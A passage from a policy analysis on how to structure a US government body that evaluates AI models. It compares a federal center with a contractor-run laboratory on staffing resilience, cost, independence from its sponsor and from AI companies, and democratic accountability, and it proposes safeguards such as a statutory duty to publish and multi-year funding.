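| One-year federal hiring freeze | 85 remain | 97 remain (17 federal, 80 laboratory) |
| Dismissal of all federal probationers | 80 remain | 96 remain (16 federal, 80 laboratory) |
| 30 percent cut in staff, shared equally | 70 remain, after a federal layoff procedure | 70 remain, with the laboratory cuts probably first |
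| Order not to publish | Applies to all 100 | Applies directly to 20; the contract decides for the other 80 |

The mixed body keeps more people through a freeze or a mass dismissal, but it is more fragile than its headcount suggests. If four of the eight technical people in the core left, the remaining four would have to check the results of 80 evaluators. An official who wanted to control the body could also focus on its three federal leaders. A mixed body therefore needs some spare technical staff in the core, even though cutting them would look like an obvious way to save money.

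Both versions would cost more than the center has now. At the Software Engineering Institute's average of about $186,000 per employee, 100 people would cost $18.6 million a year. The House bill would authorize $20 million, leaving $1.4 million for the extra computing that AI tests require. The discussion draft's $100 million would be ample for a body of this size.

### Dependence on the sponsor and on AI companies

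The strongest argument against a laboratory is that its operator would depend on the department that might want to suppress its results. Staff at the National Center for Atmospheric Research have a separate employer, but the White House still announced that it would break up the center.

Having several federal customers would help, as the Bell Report argued in 1962 for policy research. The laboratory might test models for the Defense Department and study biological risks for the health agencies, so a dispute with Commerce would not threaten all its income. SamSearch's *FAR 35.017-5—Terminating an FFRDC* (2026) explains that another agency may be able to take over sponsorship of an FFRDC its sponsor no longer needs. But every federal customer answers to the same president, so having several customers protects the laboratory better against a hostile cabinet secretary than against the White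 House.

A laboratory could also become too close to the companies it tests. It would need access to their unreleased models, and its researchers might hope to work for them later. A university that ran the laboratory might receive research grants or free computing from them. The Department of Energy's *Federally Funded Research and Development Center Sponsoring Agreement* (2024), a standard contract clause, requires independence because an FFRDC may see sensitive and proprietary data. Commerce could use the same clause and require the operator to disclose any money it receives from AI companies.

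A federal center has this problem too. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), OpenAI urged policymakers to give the center more money and support. The company may only want competent testing, but a center that relies on companies for both political support and voluntary access has reason to avoid offending them. The discussion draft would have let the center charge fees to large developers, making it less dependent on Congress but more dependent on the industry.

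The Federation of American Scientists' newer proposal, *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), starts from the complaint that AI safety claims rest on tests by the companies themselves or by evaluators they choose. The FRONTIER Act would let developers hire their own auditors, but would have Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO) report each year on how independent those auditors are.

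### Insulation and democratic accountability

Protecting evaluators from politicians can also protect them from legitimate control. Voters did not choose the laboratory's researchers, who might exaggerate a danger, neglect one the public cares about or favor the research they enjoy. Contracting can also make mistakes harder to find, because the Freedom of Information Act generally covers a contractor's records only if an agency has obtained or controls them.

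This is a good reason to leave decisions with elected officials and their appointees. A president may reasonably conclude that a model's benefits justify its risks and allow its release against the laboratory's advice. It is much harder to justify letting him change the laboratory's estimate of those risks, because voters then could not tell what he had accepted on their behalf. Officials should be free to choose what the laboratory studies and to reject its advice, but not to change its findings.

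Officials would still choose which tests the laboratory runs, so they could avoid a result they expected to be embarrassing by not ordering the test. Reserving a small part of the laboratory's budget for tests its own scientists choose would make this harder while leaving officials in control of most of the work.

### Additional safeguards

A statutory duty to publish would address the pressure that none of the four models handles well. The House bill lets the director, whom the secretary appoints, decide whether to publish, "as the Director determines appropriate." The bill also forbids the center to release information from a developer without the developer's consent, and a company might argue that this covers test results for a model it had lent the center.

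A stronger law could require the center to publish a summary of each completed evaluation within, for example, 90 days. An official could withhold details that would help an attacker or reveal a trade secret, but would have to give written reasons and send the full report to the relevant committees of Congress. Unlike a laboratory operator, which could sue over its contract, a federal center could not sue its own department, so the law might enforce the duty by letting outsiders sue when a report is late.

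Multi-year funding would protect the program better than the staff's legal status does. The House bill authorizes money through 2032, but an authorization only permits Congress to appropriate money later. To protect the evaluators, Congress would have to appropriate several years' money at once, as it sometimes does for large projects. It would give up some control by doing so, and a future Congress could still take back any unspent money. The bill would also expire five years after enactment, so Congress would have to renew the center's legal authority after the center had made some enemies.

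Outside review is most useful when it does not require an official's permission. In the AD-X2 affair, the National Academy of Sciences could insist on conditions because the secretary of commerce needed its help. A standing panel, chosen partly by the Academy, could examine any disputed evaluation at the request of the evaluators, the company or a congressional committee. The executive branch could still obstruct the panel by delaying the security clearances its members would need to see classified results.

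Most of these safeguards need legislation. In September 2026, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (CBS News, 2026) described lawmakers as making little progress on AI. Two months later, members of both parties formed a caucus to write safety legislation, according to *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation* (Wheatley, 2026). Commerce could include a right to publish in a laboratory contract without waiting for Congress. The operator could enforce that right while the contract lasted, but a later secretary could insist on removing it at renewal.
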